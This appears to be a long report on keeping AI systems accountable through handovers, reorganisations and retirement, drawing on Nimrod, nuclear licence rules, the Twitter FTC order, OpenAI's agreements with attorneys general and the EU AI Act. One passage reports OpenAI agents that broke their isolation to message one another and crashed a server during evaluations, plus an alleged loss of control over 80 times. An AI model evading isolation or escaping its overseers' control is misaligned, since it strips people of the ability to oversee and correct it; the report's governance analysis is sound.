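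The duty falls on the firm, so it still applies when a manager leaves angrily or in a hurry. But the FCA does not ask firms to check that the new manager understands what she received, and the regime's effects on handovers, like its other effects, are poorly measured.

### Testing the people who take over

*Understanding-First AI Engineering*, which three researchers at Australia's national science agency published in November 2026, proposes such a check. They call the pattern "distributed expertise with tested handover". They observe that no one person may understand all of a complex AI system, so the organisation needs a group whose members understand different parts, know whom to ask about the rest, and can put the answers together.

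Before the organisation relies on the new group, the group has to show that it can take over the system. Its members explain the system's scope and any open questions, find the relevant experts, and apply what they know to a task. Assessors record the gaps, the group fills them, and the assessors check again. The organisation repeats the exercise when members leave or the assumptions behind the system change. After the group passes, someone with the authority to transfer responsibility still has to decide to do so.

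The researchers illustrate this with an imaginary team that takes over an AI-discovered material for storing energy. The team must explain the approved operating limits, identify which claims about the material's decay remain unsettled, and justify whom it would call if something looked wrong. Nobody has tried the pattern on a real handover, and the researchers evaluated their own design. The related commercial products they cite pass on a conversation's history or a summary of it, but none tests whether the recipient has understood it. The researchers also warn that a group can repeat an explanation correctly without understanding much, and that records of individual competence can become intrusive.

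The closest practice to this check that has outcome data is the receiver's summary in I-PASS, a medical handover programme, where it was one part of a package. A tested handover for an AI system is therefore a reasonable bet, with indirect support from medicine.

### A handover for the benefits model

Had the benefits agency prepared a handover before its merger in April, the file might have looked like this.

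| Part of the file | Entry for the benefits model | How the new owner checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | Ranks benefit claims so that staff can check the riskiest before payment. Nobody has tested it on employment service claims. | Look at the claims it handled last month |
| Versions and instructions | The exact language model and scoring model in use, and the full text of the instructions | Compare with the live settings |
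| Tests and thresholds | 1,000 past claims with known outcomes, the current threshold, and the board's limit of 40 correct claims in every 100 flagged | Rerun the test |
| Known failures | False flags rise every September when students move. Adjust the threshold until the rise ends. | Find the peak in old logs |
| Open obligations | Check flagged claims within ten working days. Report to the ombudsman twice a year, next in October. | Ask the ombudsman's office |
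| Suppliers | Who holds the contract, when it ends, and how much warning the supplier gives before replacing the model | Read the contract and call the contact |
| Access and stop controls | Who can pause the model, how long it takes, and how staff check claims meanwhile | Pause it |
| Rejected alternatives | A scoring model that used postcodes flagged far too many people in poor districts | Ask whoever rejected it |

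The third column stops people from trusting the file just because it exists. In the spirit of the FCA's guidance, the previous owner should add a page of opinion at the front on what worries her most and what she would fix first.

AI tools can help keep the file current. Storey's tool searches recent changes for unrecorded decisions, then prompts the developer to explain what they decided, why, and what alternatives they considered. A record of the alternatives would have included the postcode model. Storey leaves the writing to people, on the theory that explaining a decision helps them understand it, but has not yet tested this.

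The new team then takes a test in three parts. The first part is to rerun the evaluation. Suppose that in March the model flagged 200 of the 1,000 test claims, and 72 of those (36 per cent) were in order. If the new team gets about the same result, it knows how to run the evaluation, and the model has probably not changed. If 90 of 200 flagged claims are in order (45 per cent), either the team has made a mistake or the supplier has replaced the language model since March. The team needs to know which before anyone signs.

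In the next part of the test, the new team diagnoses a past incident. The old team leaves one known failure out of the file until the test is over, and gives the new team the logs from that time. If the incident is last September's rise in false flags, the new team has to work out that the cause was students changing address. The team may use any record or tool, and call anyone who will still be available after the handover. If it could phone the analyst, who leaves in May, the exercise would not test how it will cope in June. Failing would have shown the agency that its truck factor on this question was one.

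Finally, the new owner pauses the system for an hour on a quiet day, while staff check a random sample of claims by hand. The new owner in the story would have found out at once that he needed permission to pause it from a board that met monthly.

The judge should be someone who gains nothing from a quick handover, such as an internal auditor or the owner of another system. The outgoing owner wants to get on with her new job and the incoming owner's manager wants the post filled, so both have a reason to hurry. The team can use AI tools if it will have them later, but a person should explain the results aloud, because the ombudsman will question a person.

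After the test, the new owner either signs an acceptance or refuses in writing, with reasons. The acceptance gives the date and hour at which responsibility moves, so the system always has exactly one owner. It also lists the gaps the test exposed, who will close each one, and by when. The agency sends a copy to the ombudsman, who then knows whom to ask when a report is late. If nobody will sign, the agency has good reason to reconsider the reorganisation before it goes ahead.

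The previous owner stays available to advise for an overlap period but no longer makes decisions. Two hours a week for three months may be enough for questions and for reviewing the new owner's first changes, but the length should depend on the system's calendar. An overlap from April to June would miss both the September rise and the October report, so the agency should reserve a day of her time in each of those months. Her new managers in finance need to agree to this in writing, or her new job will take up the time.

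An organisation can't do all this for every system. In an invented example, 400 systems each change owner 1.5 times a year, and a full handover takes eight days of staff time. The 600 handovers would take 4,800 days a year, the work of about 22 people. If the organisation kept the full version for the 40 most dangerous systems and gave the rest a half-day version, with the file and the shutdown rehearsal, the total would be 750 days, the work of between three and four people. This follows the principle that the hospital studies suggest, which is to put the effort where a bad handover could do most harm.

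### When the old team has gone

Managers sometimes dismiss the old team before anyone thinks about a handover. Naur considered a program dead once its team dissolved, even if it kept running and producing useful results. People notice only when they need to change the program and nobody knows how. That may happen sooner with a rented language model, because the supplier can change the model.

Financial firms prepare for a senior manager's sudden departure with a "living will". *SMCR Handover Procedures, Living Will* (2019), from the British trade body TISA, describes this as a record of current problems and how the firm is handling them, which the manager updates often so that the firm can carry on if the manager falls seriously ill or dies. The handover file for an AI system can do the same job if the system's owner updates it every few months instead of writing it in her final week.

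Without such a record, the new team has to rebuild the knowledge while the system is running. It should make no optional changes at first, since Naur's compiler decayed through additions by people who did not understand it. It should also ask the supplier to keep the current language model available. Meanwhile, staff can check a random sample of 200 flagged claims by hand. If 110 are in order, the true rate among all flagged claims is probably between 48 and 62 per cent. The new team may never learn that the old board's limit was 40 per cent, but it can ask the new board to set a limit.

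Obligations are easier to recover from outside the organisation. The new owner can write to the ombudsman, the supplier, the auditors and groups that represent claimants to ask what the old agency promised each of them. The ombudsman, for example, probably still has the chief executive's letter. Asking takes little work, but it is awkward for the department to admit that it doesn't know what was promised.

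The team can learn much of the model's behaviour by experiment. It might take 100 old claims, change only the address on each, and count how many the model newly flags. Two years of logs would show two September peaks, so the logs are worth saving through a merger even when the computers that hold them are being retired. The hardest thing to recover is why earlier designs were rejected. But if the team tests every proposed change for its effect on rich and poor districts, it will discover the problem with postcodes even though nobody remembers the earlier attempt.

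Former staff may help if the organisation pays them. Three days of the analyst's time would probably have cost far less than a month of experiments. Agreeing on this in the redundancy terms is easier than asking a year later, when the analyst may be busy or bitter, or may have forgotten the work.

Each entry in the rebuilt file needs a label showing whether the team knows it, inferred it or only guessed it. Otherwise, within a year, people will treat a guess about the threshold as the agency's actual reason for it.

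The executive who approved the dismissals should remain the system's accountable owner until the new team passes the three-part test, which should have a fixed date. If the team fails, staff should switch to the manual fallback while the department decides whether to repair or replace the model.

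## Reviewing a reorganisation before it takes effect

An organisational change review is a documented assessment, made before a reorganisation takes effect, of which safety duties it will move, weaken or drop. Operators of British nuclear sites have to assess reorganisations in advance because, like changes to the plant, they can affect safety. A handover test usually comes too late to influence a merger, because managers have already settled on it by the time a new owner fails the test. A British military accident shows why an earlier review is worthwhile.

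### Eight years of change before the Nimrod fire

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force (RAF) patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry and reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He explained in *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), a speech to the nuclear industry, that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. One chapter of the inquiry's report, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, attributes the failure to deal with the danger earlier partly to reorganisation.

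In 1998 a team from the RAF's Inspectorate of Flight Safety reviewed the Nimrod fleet, which was nearly 30 years old. The team found low staffing, declining experience, and crews trying to fly as much as before with fewer serviceable aircraft. At a meeting that September, officials dismissed the report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The same year, the government's Strategic Defence Review began a long restructuring of the Ministry of Defence, during which the inspectorate ceased to exist.

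In 2000 the ministry merged the logistics commands of the army, navy and air force, and the new organisation's chief told it to cut costs by a fifth within about five years. The ministry also moved responsibility for equipment to about 100 project teams, each largely free to run its own aircraft or vehicles, and removed layers of management that had checked the engineers' work. By 2002 the savings were behind schedule. The consultants McKinsey recommended cutting staff by 20 to 40 per cent, and further restructuring followed in 2004 and 2005. The post of Chief Engineer of the RAF was abolished, along with a tier of senior officers in the chain that delegated authority over airworthiness (an aircraft's fitness to fly safely). The leader of the Nimrod team told the inquiry he felt "abandoned" when that tier disappeared.

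The ministry had taken some care over the merger of 2000. The senior officers of the old commands stayed in place for a transitional year, and each service kept a senior officer in the new organisation. These precautions covered only that merger, but the changes continued for six more years.

The Nimrod Review concluded that organisational failures were "a significant causal factor" in the loss of the aircraft. The Nimrod team was busy cutting costs and restructuring, and gave too little attention to the aircraft's safety case, the document that should have identified its dangers and shown that it was safe to fly. Haddon-Cave, who led the review, thought this partly explained the failings of individual officers but did not excuse them.

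His conclusion is a judgement about one accident, made with hindsight. The team was also supporting two wars and keeping an old aircraft in service because its replacement was late, so nobody can say how much better it would have done without the restructuring. But the inquiry did establish which checks had gone. The Nimrod had a named owner throughout, so a register of owners would have looked complete even though the ministry had removed the people who could question the owner's work.

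In December 2009 the defence secretary told MPs how the government would respond to the Nimrod review. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) lists a new military aviation authority first among the measures. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) regulates air safety across the armed forces and is independent of the people who fly, design and maintain the aircraft. Under it, named senior officers called duty holders answer personally for the safety of the aircraft they operate. An annex to a report by the MAA External Audit Panel records that in 2011–12 the authority still had to clarify how responsibilities were divided between the duty holders and the organisations that support them. The new arrangement therefore took years to settle, but it put oversight of air safety outside the chain of command that had kept reorganising.

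### What nuclear sites do before they reorganise

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches conditions to every British nuclear site licence. Licence Condition 36, set out in ONR's *LC 36*, requires the licence holder to control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety. The holder must classify changes by their importance to safety and justify them in writing. ONR can order the holder to halt a change, and the holder then needs ONR's consent to resume. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024), a guide for inspectors, and the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025) explain how this works in practice.

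The work starts long before anyone proposes a reorganisation. Each site keeps a baseline, a record of every post that could affect nuclear safety and the skills each one needs. Managers use it to find weak points, such as a job that only one person can do. In the Forum's example, a safety manager is about to retire and nobody has a plan to replace her. That calls for immediate action even if no reorganisation is planned.

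When a reorganisation is proposed, the people proposing it compare the new structure with the baseline. The Ministry of Defence's *Organisational Change* (2020), which comes from outside the nuclear industry, gives the most practical instructions for this step. The person managing the change maps every task from the old organisation to the new one and identifies who is accountable for it and who carries it out. The map includes tasks outside someone's main job, such as emergency response, and informal, unwritten knowledge.

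The site then rates the change by the harm it could do if managers planned it or carried it out badly. The rating determines how much checking follows, so it ignores any precautions managers intend to take. Otherwise a manager could escape scrutiny by promising a precaution that did not yet exist.

| Category | Example | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| 1, major | Large-scale downsizing of a function important to safety | ONR formally agrees |
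| 2, significant | A wide transfer of responsibilities | The site writes to ONR at least 20 working days ahead, and waits if ONR wants to review the change |
| 3, minor | A change within one unit that has safety duties | An independent expert reviews it, and the site enters it in a register that ONR can sample |
| 4, insignificant | A change to one post with little effect on safety | A manager approves it after someone independent has checked the category |

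A site could avoid the upper categories by dividing a large reorganisation into many small ones, which ONR calls "salami slicing". ONR therefore expects an overarching assessment of any large change, covering the combined risk and how the parts affect each other, since one manager may be counting on a team that another is about to cut.

Qualified people with no part in the change challenge the assessment, and the site's nuclear safety committee advises on the most serious cases. The transfer then happens in stages separated by hold points, where it pauses until there is evidence that earlier actions are complete. New staff may work alongside the old staff for a time. Managers watch for early signs of strain, such as overtime and maintenance backlogs, and keep the ability to reverse the change where the stakes are high. A later review checks whether the change worked. The Ministry of Defence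 times this review to catch delayed effects, and expects managers to recheck the risk assessments at least every six months until the new organisation has settled.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives chemical plants similar guidance. Its *Chemical Information Sheet No CHIS7* reports that companies often analyse organisational changes less thoroughly than changes to the plant, sometimes with fatal consequences, as at the chemical company Hickson & Welch in 1992. It explains that people understand the effects of organisational change less well and lack accepted methods for making it safe. HSE's *Why is organisational change an issue?* suggests having independent experts review the plans. The Forum adds the case of Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia, where workers died in an explosion after the company had moved key experts away from the site.

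### What the inspections found

ONR's inspection reports show that even well-staffed organisations under a legal duty find this hard. AWE, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, received improvement notices, which are formal orders to correct a failing. In ONR's *LC36 compliance inspection* (2021), inspectors looked at how AWE maintained its baseline, dealt with weak points and controlled changes, and found clear progress against its plans. According to ONR's *Compliance with meeting the requirements of LC36 improvement notices* (2022), AWE still missed the deadline for meeting the notices in full, but the inspector considered a letter of advice sufficient. AWE had adequate evidence that it had properly managed the four organisational changes the inspector sampled.

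Regulators have also used the condition to investigate problems. ONR inspected the Devonport naval dockyard in early 2022 after noticing changes in who was accountable for what and a series of incidents in the main nuclear facilities (ONR, *Devonport Royal Dockyard (DRDL), compliance inspection of Licence Condition (LC) 36*, 2022). At Dounreay, a former research site in Scotland, inspectors visited during a reorganisation called "Fit For the Future" to consider whether it was affecting safety (ONR, *Dounreay inspection ID 53382*, 2024). The Dounreay report gives no rating. Few AI systems have an oversight body that would inspect the organisation responsible for them during a merger.

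These inspections test whether a site follows the procedure. They cannot show whether the procedure prevents serious accidents, because such accidents are too rare. Suppose one reorganisation in 500 led to a serious accident, and reviews halved that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a standard test, researchers would need about 23,500 reviewed reorganisations and as many unreviewed ones.

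With AI systems, an organisation could find out much sooner whether these reviews work, because many systems make thousands of decisions a month and some of their errors are easy to count. A large organisation could review half of its reorganisations, chosen at random, and a year later compare the error rates of systems in the reviewed and unreviewed groups.

### The benefits merger, reviewed in March

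If the benefits agency had done this review in March, before its April merger, it could have mapped the duties attached to its AI system like this.

| Duty | Old holder | New holder | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer for the model | Head of claims checking | Nobody until July | Three months without an owner |
| Stop the model | Head of claims checking, within an afternoon | Monthly change board | A wait of up to a month |
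| Keep to the limit of 40 correct claims in every 100 flagged | The agency's board | Nobody | A savings target that rewards more flags |
| Review the error rate each month | A committee of the board | Nobody | No one will see the rate rise |
| Adjust the threshold in September | Analyst | Nobody after May | The manual does not mention it |
| Report to the ombudsman | Chief executive | Nobody | The next report is due in October |
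| Approve new uses | Head of claims checking | Nobody | Employment service staff can run their own claims through it |

An organisation chart would have shown only the first of these gaps, because most of the duties were a small part of somebody's job. The reviewers would have had to talk to the analyst to fill in the row about September. ONR warns that an assessment is often unlikely to be adequate unless reviewers consult the affected staff, who may be the only people who know what their work involves.

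The merger also shows how salami slicing can happen without anyone intending it. Different people have sensible reasons for approving the changes that create these gaps, and each change looks minor until someone reviews them together.

Without precautions, the merger could leave people waiting weeks for money they need, so the agency should put it in a high category. Someone outside the merger team, such as an internal auditor, would challenge the table, and the agency would tell the ombudsman about the merger before it happened.

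Three hold points would close most of the gaps. The model does not move until an interim owner has shown that she can stop it. The analyst does not leave until somebody else can explain the September rise. The model does not handle employment claims until staff have tested it on them. The merger can still go ahead on schedule while the model stays under its old arrangements for a few more weeks.

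The agency should hold its later check in November. In July the model would still have appeared to be working well, because the rise in false flags and the missing report both came in the autumn.

### When nobody accepts a system

A review may find that nobody in the new organisation will take responsibility for a system. Under the procedure for keeping the register current, managers have 20 days to find an owner, after which staff switch to a fallback agreed at launch, such as narrowing the system's use or pausing it. The Ministry of Defence has a similar rule for dangerous work, under which managers may have to stop an activity until controls are in place. If nobody has accepted the system after perhaps 90 days, the organisation should retire it. The executive who approved the reorganisation should answer for the system until it has an owner or is retired.

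Narrowing a system is suitable when people depend on it and the executive can supervise it on a smaller scale. The benefits model could go back to handling only the old agency's claims. If staff can check 300 flagged claims in ten working days and the model flags 500, they can raise the threshold until it flags 300, which would at least keep the promise to the ombudsman. Pausing is better when nobody understands the system well enough to supervise it, or when it acts on people directly, like an agent that changes claimants' records.

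A pause can also hurt people. Suppose a hospital has 100 scans waiting, radiologists who read 20 a day, and software that ranks the scans by urgency. The software moves a new scan with signs of a stroke to the front, and a doctor sees it within hours. If the hospital pauses the software and reads the scans in order of arrival, that patient waits five days. The hospital should limit the software to the kinds of scan it has been tested on, and pause it only if its rankings are worse than the order of arrival.

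Pausing a system often harms different people from those its errors harm. The benefits model wrongly holds up some claimants' payments, but pausing it would let more wrong payments through at taxpayers' expense. The executive should write down estimates of both harms before deciding whether to pause the model, and tell the people affected what will change.

Staff may also have lost the ability to do the work by hand. Pausing the system for an hour on a quiet day, as in a handover test, shows that the off switch works but is little evidence that staff could manage without the system for a month. The organisation can check this by having staff handle a batch of real cases by hand every year and comparing the results.

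The default for a system that nobody has accepted by the deadline affects how managers behave beforehand. If the system carries on running, nobody has a reason to accept it. But if the organisation threatens to switch off an essential system, a manager may accept it just to keep it running, even though she cannot control it. The requirement that an owner be able to stop the system therefore has to apply in emergencies too. Managers could also refuse a useful system because it makes their unit look bad, which is one reason an executive, not the refusing manager, should make the final decision to retire it.

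### What retirement leaves behind

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes six kinds of residue that can remain in an organisation after a system is switched off, each with a question that an auditor could answer from evidence. The examples in the last column apply them to the benefits model.

| Residue | Question for an auditor | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Do records still contain the system's classifications? | A "high risk" mark on a claimant's file |
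| Procedures | Do staff still work as if its output existed? | A form that cannot go forward without a risk score |
| Capability | Could staff do the job competently without it? | Checkers who have never picked out a doubtful claim themselves |
| Equity | Are particular people still bearing harm from it? | A claimant in debt after a six-week delay |
| Accountability | Can the organisation name who must put things right? | Complaints addressed to an agency that no longer exists |
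| Legitimacy | Do outsiders distrust the institution, even if it never harmed them? | Claimants who expect the next system to be unfair |

A system can be left with no one accountable for it after it has stopped running. The register should therefore keep a retired system listed, with a named owner, until the organisation has corrected the records and settled the complaints.

Frimpong bases the argument on two cases of very different strength. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that looked for fraud in childcare benefit applications and treated dual nationality as a risk factor. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. That year, government reports showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The authority's officials and their demands for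 repayment caused much of this harm, so not all of it came from the algorithm, but it plainly outlasted the algorithm's use.

The other case is a recruiting tool that Amazon built between 2014 and 2017 and abandoned because it marked down women. Nobody outside Amazon knows whether it changed how recruiters judged applicants, and Frimpong presents any lasting effect as an inference.

Frimpong proposes a procedure for withdrawing a system, which starts with a signed decision and an archive of the system's outputs and logs. The organisation then reviews past incidents, looks for contaminated data and altered routines, keeps a channel open for appeals, names an officer responsible for the remaining risk, and records what it learned. Nobody has tested the procedure. It also concentrates on what remains in the organisation and has no step for deleting the old code or cancelling the system's access.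 Knight Capital's losses came from a retired function left on its servers, so withdrawing a system needs those steps too.

Frimpong doubts that many organisations would adopt the procedure voluntarily, since they would have to produce the evidence most likely to be used against them. Companies that documented their failures honestly would be at a disadvantage to competitors that did not. Large buyers or regulators would have to insist on the procedure, and the law would need to protect honest reports, as it does for aviation incident reports. The same difficulty applies to organisational change reviews. A nuclear site carries them out because its licence requires it, whereas the benefits agency would have to choose to look for reasons to slow its own merger.

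### Secret plans, overnight announcements and paperwork

Companies often plan mergers and layoffs in secret, to avoid moving the share price or alarming staff, which seems to rule out asking the staff what they do. Nuclear sites face the same conflict. ONR expects a site planning redundancies to start talking to it before the legal consultation with staff begins, and the Forum recommends restricting access to the documents while the plans are confidential.

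An up-to-date baseline makes a confidential review possible. If the register had recorded that only the analyst understood the September rise, two or three people could have seen, without speaking to her or anyone else, that making her redundant was dangerous. They would have missed whatever the register left out, so the organisation needs to complete the review with the staff after the announcement and before anyone leaves. It can also keep a short list of people whose departure for any reason would need a handover, and check any redundancy plan against it.

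Governments can reorganise even faster. A prime minister can abolish a department in a day, as Britain's did with its technology department in July 2026, and no regulator could have stopped that change. But a department's AI systems need not change hands the same day. The cabinet can immediately change which minister answers to parliament, while officials keep their existing duties for each system until a new owner has accepted it. ONR's guide allows for temporary arrangements of this kind, provided they have a fixed duration and a plan for ending them.

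The Forum acknowledges that politics may sometimes limit what an organisation can tell people and when, but still expects it to control the change. A department would find this advice easier to follow if it had prepared its map of duties before the reorganisation began. Officials could then start on the first day with the systems that can do the most harm, instead of having to find out which systems the department runs.

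Reviews can also turn into paperwork, as the Nimrod's safety case did. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared it with the ministry's Nimrod team, and the technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* reproduces a passage in which Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said that it missed the key dangers. Appointing an independent adviser therefore does not guarantee a thorough review.

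Some rules discourage people from reporting problems. The Ministry of Defence wants its assessments of top-level reorganisations to include a clear declaration that, as far as anyone can tell at the time, the change will not harm health and safety. Anyone completing such an assessment has to contradict the declaration to report a problem. It would be better to have them name the most serious remaining gap and the person who has agreed to accept it. Staff who have been through several reorganisations may be reluctant to point out gaps to their managers, so the reviewer should come from outside their reporting line.

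Too many reviews can have the same effect, because people who fill in a long form every week stop thinking about it. The nuclear rules limit the work by letting sites replace one qualified person with another without a review, and by letting a line manager approve the smallest changes. The Forum also warns that drawn-out changes put stress on staff, so a review that adds months of uncertainty can create the problem it was meant to prevent.

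An organisation can test its reviews by comparing them with what happened after each change. ONR's inspectors sample completed changes, interview people from the board to the workforce, and ask whether the staff in the listed posts can realistically do the work. For an AI system, the auditor can choose three duties from last year's table and ask the person listed as the new holder of each to carry it out.

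## Duties in law and contract that outlast a restructuring

A nuclear site's licence requires the company to review its reorganisations, whoever is in charge. Many other legal duties also belong to the organisation as a legal person, so it cannot cancel them by moving a team or abolishing a post.

A duty is less secure when the legal person that owes it changes. Suppose the company that rents a language model to the benefits agency has promised to give 30 days' warning before replacing it. If another company buys the supplier's shares, the supplier still exists and the promise holds. If the two companies merge, the surviving one normally takes on both sets of duties. But a buyer that takes only the model, the computers and the customer list can generally leave the supplier's liabilities behind. Courts make exceptions, for instance when the buyer is really the old company under a new name.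 Otherwise the agency still has a sound legal claim against the supplier, but the supplier no longer has the model or any engineers.

Regulators who expect a restructuring can write terms to cover it. They did so for OpenAI and Twitter.

### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware. In 2024 it planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business, and that October Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review, on which she worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. In 2025 OpenAI changed the plan so that the nonprofit would keep control and the business would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Jennings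 agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI made a list of commitments. Bonta secured similar terms in a signed agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

Both sets of terms centre on the Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors that stays with the nonprofit. The committee can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company must sign a contract giving the committee an effective right to approve the company's decisions on safety and security. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be a member of that board. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

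The California agreement covers some kinds of reorganisation. The rule about ignoring shareholders' interests extends to decisions of "any successor committee", so OpenAI could not escape it by renaming the committee. The paragraphs on the committee's powers lack those words, but the nonprofit has to warn the attorney general before any material change to its authority. The agreement names Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as the first chair. Fortune (2025) noted that he was the only person named in it besides Bonta. His rights belong to the post, so they will pass to the next chair.

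The nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in its rights as a shareholder, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Jennings also obtained a promise of advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. Neither set of terms clearly covers the staff who test the models, so OpenAI could probably divide up the team that assesses catastrophic risks without first notifying Bonta.

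The nonprofit's control also lasts only as long as it holds a special class of shares, called Class N, and its own board decides whether to give them up. This matters more now that OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California can enforce these terms. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets, can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review major transactions, and must be able to meet senior people from the company every quarter. Disputes under the California agreement go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. Users and employees are not parties to the agreement, and it sets no penalty for a breach.

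### The committee's first year

Some critics doubted from the start that the nonprofit would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

There is now a little evidence that it has. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said that at other times its requests for more data had held up a release, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that follows OpenAI's compliance, reports this testimony and finds it encouraging, but notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows which models were involved or why.

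The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test. OpenAI's agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had been exchanging messages since May. A team had noticed some of this but did not understand its significance. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. The software that reads models' reasoning for signs of trouble was not running on those evaluations.

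These were decisions about safety and security, on which the nonprofit is supposed to have the final say. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about them at the time. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation. The power to stop a release is little help against a danger that arises during testing unless someone tells the committee in time.

The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The agreement requires the company to give the nonprofit, for free, the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement. The committee could therefore ask for staff, and may have some that OpenAI has not announced. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI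 that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

OpenAI did meet one deadline. The nonprofit had a year to find a second director who was not also on the company's board, and it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the year was up. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that he would serve on the safety committee and did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, calls the appointment the bare minimum, since the other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors sit on both boards. Those nine would have to overrule themselves if the two boards disagreed.

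California has since sued. Bonta's office opened an investigation in September 2026 and then issued a subpoena, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November against both the nonprofit and the company, alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and then refused to give investigators details of all the incidents.

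OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and commissioned an independent one. The company also said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business. It does not cite the 2025 agreement. The agreement may still have made the case easier to bring, because it gave the attorney general's office a year of regular contact with the company. But if the allegation about the subpoena is true, that contact did not produce the information his office needed. The suit names both legal entities, so neither can avoid it by claiming the other is responsible.

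### The order that followed Twitter

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, writes its orders to remain in force after a company is sold. In 2011 Twitter settled charges that weak security had let hackers into users' accounts, and accepted an order governing its security for 20 years. In May 2022 it paid $150m and accepted a stricter order after the government accused it of breaking the first one by using phone numbers collected for security to target advertising.

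The 2022 order applies to Twitter and its "successors and assigns", meaning whoever takes over the company or its business. Twitter had to put qualified employees in charge of a privacy and security programme, have a senior manager certify its compliance every year, and hire outside assessors. It also had to notify the FTC within 14 days of a merger, sale or similar change that might affect compliance.

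Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022. About two weeks later the chief privacy officer, the chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer resigned. The Verge published a message in which a company lawyer warned colleagues that engineers would have to certify for themselves that their work met the FTC's requirements.

The order remained binding after Musk merged Twitter into a new company, X Corp., in 2023. X asked a federal court to release it from the order, and in November 2023 a judge refused.

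The order could not keep the privacy programme staffed, however. In a September 2023 court filing, government lawyers cited testimony from former employees that departures had left many of the programme's controls with nobody responsible for them. The obligation still applied and the commission was paying attention. It could demand that X appoint new owners for the controls, but it could not supply the previous owners' knowledge of the systems.

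In December 2022 Musk told employees to give outside journalists full access to Twitter's internal systems. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, told Congress in 2024 that long-serving security employees had stepped in. Employees looked things up for the journalists instead of giving them direct access. Users' private messages were protected by a legal duty and by people who remembered what it required. If those employees had left with the executives, the FTC could have sought a penalty under its order only after the journalists had seen the data.

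### What the European Union and California require

Orders like Twitter's come after a company has broken the law, whereas the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets general duties in advance. Its strictest rules for deployed systems cover "high-risk" uses, including decisions about jobs, credit and public benefits. If the benefits agency were in the EU, its scoring model would probably count as high-risk.

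Article 17 requires the provider, usually the organisation that developed the system, to maintain a quality management system. This must include an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. The framework need not name anyone, so a provider could list job titles and then leave the jobs empty. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. That comes close to requiring an accountable owner, but the duty covers supervising the system in use, and the people assigned need not have the power to change the system.

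Article 18 requires a provider to keep its technical documents for ten years after putting a system on the market. If the provider goes bankrupt or closes before then, national rules must ensure that the authorities can still obtain the documents. However, the people who could interpret them may have moved elsewhere.

Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must still cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had specified that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one. When employment service staff began running their own claims through the benefits model, that change of purpose might have made the new department its legal provider without any manager noticing.

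Providers also have to register most high-risk systems in an EU database and keep the entries up to date. An entry covers the provider's contact details, the system's purpose and whether it is still in use. The provider has to update the entry when the company's details change, but not when responsibility moves from one manager to another.

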